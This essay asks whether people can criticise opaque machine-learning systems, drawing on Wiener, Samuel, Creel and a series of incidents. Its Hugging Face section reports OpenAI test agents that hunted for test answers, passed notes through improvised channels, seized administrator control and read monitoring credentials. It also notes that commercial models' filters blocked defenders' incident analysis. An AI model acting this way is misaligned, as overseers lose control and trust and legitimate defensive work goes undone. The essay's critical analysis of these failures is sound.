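# Can people criticise machine learning systems whose workings they cannot inspect?

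## Learned systems and what makes one a black box

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs get their behaviour from examples rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. Learned systems now help to decide on loans, write software and act on the internet. The people affected often cannot find out how a system reached a particular output, and quite often its makers cannot either. Such a system is a black box, meaning that people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot see or cannot understand how it turns one into the other. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that human criticism of machines, though possible in theory, may arrive too late to help. Whether people can criticise a black box at all depends on what makes it one. Its workings may be secret, or a reader may lack the mathematics to follow them. Some systems are hard to understand even for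 experts who can see every number in them.

### Rules that nobody wrote

A conventional program for granting loans might contain the line "refuse if the applicant missed more than two payments last year". Somebody chose the number two, and a critic can at least ask that person why. The designers of a learned system choose only a general form with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a procedure for setting them. The procedure adjusts the weights until the results fit a collection of past cases, called the training data.

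In the preface he added to the second edition (1961) of *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener describes an early case, a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The program rated every permissible move by a handful of quantities, including the number of pieces on each side and their mobility, gave each quantity a weighting, and played the move with the highest total. Wiener remarked that up to that point the program was rigid. But at times it reset the weightings itself, by fitting them to a function that equals 1 for games won and 0 for games lost. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat Samuel, who had chosen the quantities but not how much each should count.

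The arithmetic is easy to follow on a toy scale. Take a lender whose system computes

score = w₁ × income + w₂ × missed payments

with income in tens of thousands. The two facts about the applicant are the input, the score is the output, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Suppose that they start at 0.5 and −1. An applicant with an income of 4 and one missed payment gets a score of 1. This applicant in fact defaulted, which the lender's records mark as 0, so the system was off by 1, and the squared error is 1 as well. The gradient is the list of numbers that gives, for each weight, how steeply the error rises as that weight rises; here it is 8 for w₁ and 2 for w₂. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. With a step of one hundredth of the gradient, the weights become 0.42 and −1.02, and the same applicant's score drops to 0.66. After thousands of such steps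 over thousands of applicants the weights settle, and they may predict defaults rather well. No person picked 0.42.

A neural network combines many of these sums. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 had a single output unit, which gave 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. Modern networks stack such units in layers, and each layer takes the results of the one before. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation, which changes with the input even though the weights stay fixed after training. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, takes in a stretch of text and uses billions of weights to compute a probability for each fragment of text that could come next.

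### Wiener's black and white boxes

Wiener defined the terms "black box" and "white box", which were already in loose use, in a footnote to the same preface. A black box is a piece of apparatus, such as an electrical network with two input and two output terminals, that performs a definite operation on its present and past input, but we need not know anything about its inner structure. A white box is a similar network that its builders designed, following a structural plan, to produce a relation between input and output that they had chosen beforehand.

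Wiener used the terms "black box" and "white box" to describe a method of analysis. An engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into an unknown circuit, the black box, and into a set of white boxes. The engineer then multiplies the output of each white box by that of the black box and averages the product over time. These averages give the proportions in which to combine the white boxes so that together they behave like the black box. Wiener noted that the combination's internal structure may be vastly different, so the method reproduces the black box's behaviour without revealing how it works inside.

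Under the definition in Wiener's footnote, a box is white because somebody planned the relation between its input and output. Nobody planned that relation in a learned system, so inspecting its internals does not make it a white box. Engineers now use the terms more loosely. Black-box access means permission only to send inputs and see outputs, while white-box access means permission to read and run a model's internals: its weights, activations and gradients. A researcher can therefore have full white-box access to a system that Wiener would not have called a white box.

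### Secrecy, skill and scale

Opacity, the property of being a black box, is always relative to a person. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the starting point for much of the later discussion, distinguishes three sources of it. A company or state may keep a system secret. The workings may be public but unintelligible to a reader without technical training. Or the scale and character of the computation may make it hard to understand, a difficulty Burrell traced to a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematical optimisation and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

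Different sources of opacity call for different remedies, which is why Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) set out to draw up a fuller taxonomy in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*. A letting agency might rank tenants by ten confidential lines of code. The system is a black box to the tenants, but the agency's programmer understands it easily, and if a court ordered the code published, any competent outsider could work out the rule in an afternoon. The developer of a large language model, by contrast, can have all the relevant training and print out every weight, and still be unable to tell from the printout why the model answered a question as it did.

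Philosophers of science had met the same difficulty in computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, argued that computational science makes humans less central to the pursuit of knowledge. Humphreys defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Learning more can therefore remove ordinary opacity, but not essential opacity. Which elements are relevant depends on the person, just as one mathematician needs to see a step of a proof that another finds too trivial to write down. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the history of the idea, describes Burrell's opacity of scale as a variant of Humphreys's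 notion.

Humphreys attributed much of the opacity to speed, since the computations are too fast and too complex for any group of people to reproduce. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, disagreed about speed. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, but anyone can check it afterwards from the code and logs. Length is the greater obstacle. A single pass through a language model with a billion weights, which is small by present standards, takes very roughly a billion multiplications. A clerk doing one a second without sleep would need more than thirty years, and would end up with the model's output but no explanation of it.

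That last gap is the one that matters most for criticism, and Creel's analysis gives it a name. She distinguishes three sorts of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries that algorithm out. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the machine and the data. Any of them can be present without the others, and a fault may be visible to only one:

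- Climate models grow over the years by accretion, and programmers patch them with fixes that work for no principled reason. The patches can alter what the model computes, so that nobody knows its algorithm any longer, although people wrote every line. Opacity does not need machine learning.
- Two standard software packages in cosmology contained coding errors that their users had missed. The errors came to light when scientists implemented the same model in both packages and compared the results.
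- Some American courts have used scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and these often draw on the number of past arrests. Where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race, the bias enters with the data, and a reader of the algorithm or the code would not find it.

Creel grants that someone with a neural network's weights and input could trace the response of every unit through the layers, and in that thin sense would know how the code works. They still would not know why the network classified an image correctly, or how much each unit contributed. They would know the learning procedure but not the procedure the network had learned. Engineers who are confident that they understand how their system works may be thinking of the learning procedure, which is often only a page or two of mathematics.

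Some scholars think the black box metaphor is misleading. Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, object that critics can learn plenty about an AI model without opening it, because each model has a history. It builds on known architectures and often contains parts of earlier models. They add that the label encourages critics to suppose that testing inputs and outputs must be enough. This is a fair complaint about lazy criticism, but they also concede that nobody can easily infer what a model does from its weights, and opacity of scale requires no more than that. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, argue that disclosure does not guarantee public understanding, and that people can gain some understanding without it. Published code may be inscrutable to the public, while ride-share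 drivers have worked out tactics for gaming surge prices without seeing the algorithm that sets them. This is true, but a driver who can exploit a pricing rule has not yet shown that the rule is unfair.

### Who can see what

Understanding aside, people differ in what they may look at. Four levels of access cover most cases.

| Level of access | What it allows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
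| Outputs only | Sending inputs and reading the answers | Users; most outside auditors |
| Output probabilities | Seeing how strongly the model favoured each possible answer | Some customers who connect their own software to the model; auditors by agreement |
| Weights | Running the model on one's own machines, reading activations, computing gradients | The developer; anyone, if the developer has released the weights; a few auditors by agreement |
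| Training data and records | Checking which examples went in, what the designers decided and what their tests found | The developer; regulators, as far as the law lets them demand it |

The table leaves out the person affected by a decision, who usually has less access than its first row describes. A loan applicant sees only the output for their own application, and usually cannot resubmit the form with a different income to see what changes. An auditor, someone outside the team that built a system who examines it against a stated standard, can at least try many inputs.

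Someone can also have the access described in one row without having the access described in another. A student who downloads a model's weights can read every activation but may not know what text the model was trained on. A regulator may have extensive records of the training data but be unable to run the model.

### What the developers disclose

The fullest public measure of disclosure is a yearly index of companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on a hundred yes-or-no indicators, including separate ones for open weights, specialised access, training code and outside access to data. The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training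 data, computing power, and what happens to the models once people use them. None adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with the tests on which it published results, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model scored well because of its ability or because its training data included the questions.

The average score in 2024 was 58. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the 2025 edition changed its indicators, so part of the fall may come from that change. But Wan and colleagues also record companies that have stopped publishing particular facts they used to disclose, so part of the fall is real. In any case, the index measures how much companies disclose, and a company could score 100 with a model that its own engineers do not understand.

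Developers that release a model's weights may still disclose little else about it. Among developers that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents for 41 releases with downloadable weights, up to August 2026, for 24 items about how the developers had first trained the model. The 27 releases that offered the weights and little else met 5.2 items on average. Of those, 23 stated the size of the training data, but none gave its composition by subject, enough detail for others to rebuild it, or the training code. The other 14, whose developers also shared code and data or the means to reproduce them, averaged 16.1, though the gap partly follows from how the study defined the two groups. Later releases were often less informative, with DeepSeek's models, for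 example, falling from 6 items to 3.

For some models, information about design is easier to find than information about training and data. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found that architecture and basic properties were 97 per cent documented on average across 39 models, compared with 48 per cent for training and data. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), however, notes that many companies still withhold even size and architecture. The two statements need not conflict, because they are based on different sets of models.

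Voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct developers to share information privately, according to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). A regulator may then learn a good deal about a model while its users, and the independent researchers who might have criticised it in public, learn nothing new.

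## Wiener's argument that criticism may come too late

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) began as a lecture at the American Association for the Advancement of Science meeting in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* printed it the following May. In it, he attacked a popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. People often concluded from this that a machine's makers could always step in and change what it was doing. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but he doubted that they would understand it soon enough.

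### The argument step by step

His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People may be able to understand any machine they build, sooner or later.
2. Nothing guarantees that they will understand it before it has finished its task, or even within a given number of years or generations.
3. To ward off a disaster, critics need an understanding that keeps pace with what the machine does.
4. Some of what machines do is irrevocable.
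5. Criticism of a machine may therefore be perfectly sound and of no use to anybody.

Wiener conceded only that it "may well be" true that people eventually understand the machines they build. If some machines can never be understood, his conclusion that criticism may come too late is even better supported.

The claim about speed does not depend on machines being cleverer than people. A driver who sees a wall may hit it before braking, because the car can reach the wall faster than the driver can react. This can happen even though the driver understands cars well enough and the car has no intelligence.

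Learning adds a further difficulty. Wiener's example was Samuel's checkers program, which could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of learning. He concluded that such machines were no longer under their makers' fully effective control. The program weighed only a short, rigid list of factors, and it played the endgame clumsily because it used the same strategy throughout. Even so, people who had played against it found its tactics original and sometimes quite unforeseen. Wiener thought this would happen generally, because automation leaves designers and operators without an effective grasp of many of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

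Wiener's example of an irrevocable action was a nuclear launch decided by a learning machine. The machine would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose an action that counted as a win under those rules but destroyed the country.

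Wiener argued that an operator who is able to turn off a fast machine may not know when to do so until it is too late. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles and motor nerves may be perfectly healthy. The patient falls over because he lacks feedback, the signals that report the body's position.

Wiener's bottle factory fails in the same way, but more slowly. Its owner programs it for maximum output and may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener blamed the danger mainly on machines being faster than people, but he added that similar trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is slower.

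Wiener offered two remedies. People's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance. If they use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt, they should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He illustrated the second remedy with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a talisman for £200 and receive the money as compensation for their son's death at work.

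### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out nothing that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that to believe otherwise is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

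Samuel held this view for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He also complained that people who shared Wiener's view were blaming the computer for human failings.

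Wiener's argument about timing does not depend on machines having a will. The bottle factory has none, and Samuel may well be right that no machine does. Knowing that every output follows from the programmer's instructions does not help much either, because working out what follows can take a very long time. For example, the axioms of a branch of mathematics may fit on a page, but mathematicians can spend centuries working out their consequences.

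The phrase "subsidiary intentions" is harder to apply to learned systems. The weights of the toy lending system, for example, came from the lender's records. Suppose a quirk in those records led the system to refuse good applicants from one town. Its designers would have supplied every rule that produced the refusals without intending the refusals themselves, and might not know about them for years. Samuel's account still traces the refusals to people, which helps decide who should answer for them, but it does not show that those people could have foreseen the refusals or noticed them in time.

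Wiener made this distinction himself in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964). He agreed that in one sense the designer builds in everything the checkers program does. But the designer need not have foreseen all of its new habits, and Wiener argued that if Samuel had foreseen them, he should have been able to beat the program easily. That does not follow, because a programmer can know every rule in a program that does not learn and still lose to it when it calculates further ahead. Samuel's defeats do show that he could not work out a good answer to the program's moves in the time he had during play, which is enough for the timing argument.

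Wiener also reported that Samuel, who had not been an expert at checkers, learned to beat his program again after some further instruction and practice. This took what Wiener called a considerable period, and the only consequence of the delay was that Samuel lost some games.

The two men disagreed less about responsibility than their quarrel suggests. Wiener warned in the same book against people who avoid blame for a dangerous decision by handing it to a device they cannot fully understand. Both men would have objected to a company blaming its computer for such a decision.

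### Starting the criticism earlier

In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener also improves on his remedies of 1960. People pursuing a goal usually compare intermediate results with what they expected, so that they can turn back before it is too late. They cannot do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its final goal. Wiener said that he would hate to ride on the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over when he found himself heading for a tree.

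Wiener had less faith in failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. For example, a pump can be designed to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks down. Engineers can design such a device against a danger they already understand, but it is of very little value against one that nobody has recognised.

Wiener wanted a human critic inside the process where nobody can reduce success to a formula. For example, a translation machine can offer several versions of each sentence for an expert translator to choose from, so that criticism begins much earlier than if the translator corrected a finished text. He recommended the same approach for medical diagnosis, with the machine picking out things for the doctor to consider and the doctor drawing the conclusion. Waiting for human judgement slows the machine, but Wiener thought the translator would still get through considerably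 more work than without the machine.

Wiener's book makes getting the purpose right in advance look harder than his article does. In the book, he wrote that the designer of an automatic goal-seeking machine must foresee every step of the process, whereas people working without such a machine can look a little way ahead and deal with new difficulties as they arise. The remedy for machines that nobody can interrupt therefore requires a great deal of foresight, which Wiener had just argued people are short of.

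Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has done most to revive this part of the 1960 article. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he quotes Wiener's sentence about purposes and calls the difficulty the King Midas problem, after the king who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Russell proposes that designers stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine built to remain uncertain about what people want would often calculate that it should ask them first and let them switch it off. Wiener had doubted that a machine could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient, and Russell's design is meant to keep a capable machine correctable without specifying every wish beforehand. It would also help people object in time, provided that the machine asks before it does something irrevocable, but they must still be able to judge what they are approving.

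### What the factory owner needs to know

Wiener's third step, that effective criticism requires understanding the machine, is open to doubt, and his own factory is the best counterexample. The owner only needs someone to count the unsold bottles in the warehouse, and can do without knowing how the machinery works or how the program chooses its rate of production. If the pile grows every week, the owner has good grounds for saying that the factory is failing, and can stop it.

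The ataxia example supports the same conclusion. The patient lacks information about the position of the body, and a lecture on the physiology of muscles would not supply it. Understanding a machine is different from having feedback about its effects, and feedback is often far easier to get, but Wiener tended to treat the two as one requirement.

The count of bottles works, however, because the owner already knows that unsold stock matters. Wiener observed that some dangers are not marked as dangers. A critic who does not know what kind of harm to expect may watch the wrong quantity, or watch the right one without seeing what it means. Choosing a response can also take understanding. Halting a bottle factory for a day costs little and is fairly safe, but cutting the power to a machine that is keeping a patient alive could kill the patient. The premise should therefore be weakened to the claim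 that a critic needs a sign of trouble, and enough understanding to recognise it and to choose an action that will not make things worse. The amount of understanding needed depends on the case and may be very little.

### A condition on timing

Wiener never put his point as a formula. The following inequality is a reconstruction, not taken from him or from any other source:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to irreversible harm

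The time people take to notice a fault, find its cause and correct it counts from the moment the system starts to go wrong. Suppose that a factory makes 100,000 bottles a month and sells 60,000, and that the owner will go bankrupt when 240,000 are unsold, which takes six months. An owner who counts the stock once a year may not notice until month twelve. If the owner counts at the end of every month, then takes a week to find the cause and another to cut production, the whole response takes about six weeks. The criticism then comes in time, even though the owner knows no more about the machinery than before.

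The time to understand can shrink almost to nothing if stopping the system is safe and somebody has decided beforehand what should trigger a stop. The time to act includes finding someone with the power to do something, which may be the longest part for an outside critic. Engineers can also delay the irreversible harm, for example by limiting how much a program may spend in an hour.

Harm often comes in stages, so criticism may arrive too late to prevent the first but in time to prevent the next. People also seldom know beforehand how long they have, especially when they have not thought of the danger. The inequality is therefore easier to use for finding out where the time went after an accident than for proving that a system is safe.

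### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 before it could stop a software fault that involved no machine learning. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order of October 2013, a technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market. The eighth still held a function that the firm had stopped using years before. When trading opened, incoming orders triggered this function, which kept sending out orders that the firm had already filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

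Knight had signs of the error well before the harm. From about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named it. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Once trading had begun, Knight's staff knew something was wrong but not what. To try to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old function there as well and made the problem worse. The Commission found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide its staff in such an emergency, and that it relied on its technology team to diagnose the fault while trading went on. The staff could have halted the orders with little or no diagnosis, but they needed one to repair the system while it was running.

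People had written every line of this program, so anyone at the firm with the right training could have found the fault by reading the code, given enough time.

### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software, were taking a cybersecurity test and went looking for its answers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates when people at the company noticed something.

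| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on a company server, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the server fails, responders find that agents had gained administrator control of it. They take it offline |
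| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a breach. OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the breach has affected its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert sounds, and responders begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved |

OpenAI took nine days to trace the break-in after it began, but the earliest warnings had come weeks before. In June and early July, OpenAI did not understand what the signs meant. The responders on 27 June had found the improvised message board, but on 5 July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know that it existed or why it mattered. Seeing that the agents were leaving the bounds of their test did not require reading the models' weights. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led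 to an earlier response.

Its explanation for the delay is partly organisational. Such behaviour did not fit the company's usual categories of safety or security incident, and recognising it could require several specialist teams. OpenAI is now drawing up rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a test.

The final discovery was partly luck. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked the company to revoke them. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already done so, which was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. Waiting had also put OpenAI's monitoring at risk. Axios'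 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the secrets the agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool.

The responders were fairly quick once they took the threat seriously. On 19 July they began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. At Hugging Face, the agents had taken almost thirteen hours to go from running their first commands on one machine to having administrator control across several groups of machines. An equally quick response to an alert on 11 July might have prevented some of the damage, though not the first disclosures of data.

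Hugging Face noticed the attack without OpenAI's help, but then lost time trying to understand it. According to The Record, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the company, said in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* that the team tried several models before turning to an open one that it could adapt.

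The incident is also a hard case for Samuel's account. In training, OpenAI had rewarded agents for completing tasks, and some had earned the reward by probing their surroundings or passing notes through improvised channels. The rewards strengthened those habits. As Samuel would have insisted, all this followed from rules the company had specified. But OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended, and it learned how the habits had developed only when it reviewed the training records after the attack.

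Outsiders can check only part of this history. OpenAI commissioned a review from two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed warnings and the eventual discovery fall outside those dates, so the account of the delays rests mainly on OpenAI's word. California has since sued OpenAI, accusing it of ignoring warning signs, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays a report by NBC News. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 of them public. If these allegations are correct, critics outside the company had no chance even to notice more than fifty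 of the incidents.

### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

Another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). In Australia it was already early on the 19th. OpenAI reported the access to the government on 10 September, 84 days later.

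Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises documents tabled in the Australian parliament that show where much of that time went. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the incident, which its security team had recorded by 12 August after a retrospective review covering billions of agent runs. Another 29 days passed before the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw after the weekend, on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email.

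OpenAI had at least one chance to shorten the delay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, but the subject did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, later told a parliamentary committee that OpenAI's response had not been good enough and that it should have informed those affected much sooner.

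Criticism in August or September would have come too late to stop the agent's visit. The known damage was small, since OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. But the flaw was still there when Services Australia checked, and other intruders could have used it throughout the summer. An earlier warning would have been useful against that further harm, and the agency could have acted on it without understanding the agent's reasoning.

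At the time, companies could decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The Australian government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It has not yet specified how long companies will have. In the same report, the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, says the time between the detection of a security flaw and its exploitation has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is right, even a one-day deadline could give attackers time to exploit a flaw before its owner heard of it.

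## What it means to criticise a machine

Services Australia could fix the flaw in its Medicare portal without knowing why OpenAI's agent had used it. The agency needed a report that identified the flaw, that its staff could confirm, and that reached someone with the power to fix it. In the same way, any criticism of a system is a judgement that it falls short of a stated standard, backed by evidence others can check and addressed to someone able to act on it.

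Criticism is easy to confuse with measurement, understanding, control and contestation. Measurement produces a figure but no standard for judging it. The finding that a lender's system refuses 30 per cent of applicants from one town and 10 per cent from the next becomes a criticism only when somebody argues that the rates should be closer. Understanding is knowing how the system gets from input to output, and an engineer may know this well without objecting to anything. Control is the power to stop or change the system. A newspaper can have an excellent case against a system without having this power, and an operator who has it may not know that anything is wrong. Contestation happens when a person affected by a decision challenges it before someone who can change it. This often includes criticism, but an applicant may also contest a refusal just by asking for a second look.

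### What a critic can find fault with

Complaints about the same system can concern different things, and they need different evidence. Suppose a hospital uses a learned system to read chest X-rays.

| What the critic faults | Example | What the critic needs |
|---|---|---|
| A single output | "This patient does have pneumonia" | Another way to find the right answer |
| A pattern of outputs | "It misses pneumonia more often in women" | Many outputs, with the right answers |
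| The grounds of an output | "It went by which scanner took the picture" | Knowledge of what influenced the output |
| The purpose the system serves | "The hospital uses it to turn away costly patients" | Knowledge of what the owners do with it |

Only the complaint about a system's grounds seems to require inspecting its workings. The other complaints may still be hard to support. A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid, so nobody can check that refusal against the outcome. But criticism of a system's purpose can be the easiest to support. If an employer uses software to identify staff who are likely to join a union, the objection to it gets stronger as the software gets more accurate.

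A critic can accept an output and still reject its grounds. Srinvasan, Bain and Coiera (2022), in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, report on a tool that looks for Covid-19 in X-rays. Neural networks pick out clinical signs, and a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, turns the signs into a verdict. The explanation lists the tests along the branch the tree followed. The tool's supposed accuracy was over 99 per cent, but a senior radiologist who assessed 30 cases thought 21 of the verdicts correct and five wrong, and was unsure about the other four. In four of the 21 cases with correct verdicts, the radiologist judged the explanation incomplete or incorrect. A second radiologist faulted different explanations, so criticism of grounds also depends on the critic.

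Bad grounds matter even when the output is right, because they may produce wrong outputs in other circumstances. One model correctly predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, but their risk was lower only because hospitals had been giving them more intensive care.

### The sceptical argument

Someone who thinks that nobody can criticise a black box might argue as follows:

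1. To criticise a decision, a critic must know the reasons for it.
2. Nobody can know a black box's reasons.
3. Therefore nobody can criticise a black box's decisions.

Both of the argument's premises are doubtful, but it has some support in ordinary practice. Lawyers attack a judgment by attacking the judge's reasoning, and an employee can say little against a dismissal that the manager refuses to explain. *Ethics of AI in Radiology*, a review of the medical literature, collects definitions of the black box, one of which describes machines that "render verdicts without any accompanying justification". The sceptic argues that if machines do this, critics have nothing to criticise.

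### Proofs that anyone can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, covering 372 families of related results, that an unreleased model had produced. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised another fourteen. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which relays a report by Retraction Watch, traces the withdrawals to a sign error that ruined an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

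A critic does not always need to know how an output came about. To find a sign error in a model's proof, a critic has to follow the mathematics but does not have to know how the model came up with it. Mathematicians sometimes find a proof by luck, and referees do not ask how they found it. The reasons that support a theorem are on the page, whether a person or a machine wrote them down.

OpenAI released many proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify that each step follows from the ones before. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version, but adds that such a check does not establish that a result is new or important. People must also make sure that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem, since a computer can verify a proof of the wrong theorem.

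In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. The model had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Bloom refuted the claim without needing access to the model.

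The manuscripts without a Lean version are more doubtful. An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that the company had published about half of the results without full verification, and OpenAI says that some of the unformalised ones could contain issues. It has reason to be careful about proofs that have not been fully checked. In February 2026 it released attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness in such work is "hard to establish without expert review". One attempt that OpenAI had been confident about later turned out to be incorrect, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

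Expert review is slow, and it can fail if the experts cannot follow the text. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. A Lean version of such a paper could show that the theorem is true without helping him understand why.

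Unlike a proof, most decisions do not come with the evidence needed to check them. A letter refusing a loan, for example, gives the applicant nothing to check line by line. Whether critics need the reasons behind an output therefore depends on whether they can find the right answer another way.

### Reasons and causes

The sceptic's second premise, that nobody can know a black box's reasons, assumes that the black box has reasons. Philosophers usually use "reason" to mean a consideration that counts in favour of something, and a person acts for a reason when she takes it to count in favour of what she does. A thermostat turns on the heating because a strip of metal has bent, which is only a cause. Perhaps the weights and activations of a network are only causes too. If so, the network has no hidden justification, but people can still criticise it, as they criticise a thermostat that leaves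 the house cold.

Others are willing to say that machines have reasons. *All Boxes Are Black*, an essay on the history of the black box metaphor, discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of attributing beliefs and aims to something because this helps to predict what it will do. If that is all it takes to have reasons, an observer can work out a machine's reasons from its behaviour, without inspecting its workings. The essay also warns that such attributions can be wrong. For example, a system that seems to be drawing on its memory may only be responding to its present state.

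The sceptic's argument is strongest when it is about causes rather than reasons. An applicant who suspects that her surname counted against her wants to know whether another surname would have changed the result, not whether the network "took" hers as a reason. If she cannot find out, she cannot criticise the grounds of the decision. This version of the argument is harder to answer, but it rules out criticism only of the grounds, and only until somebody finds a way to test what caused the result.

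### Thompson's table and move 37

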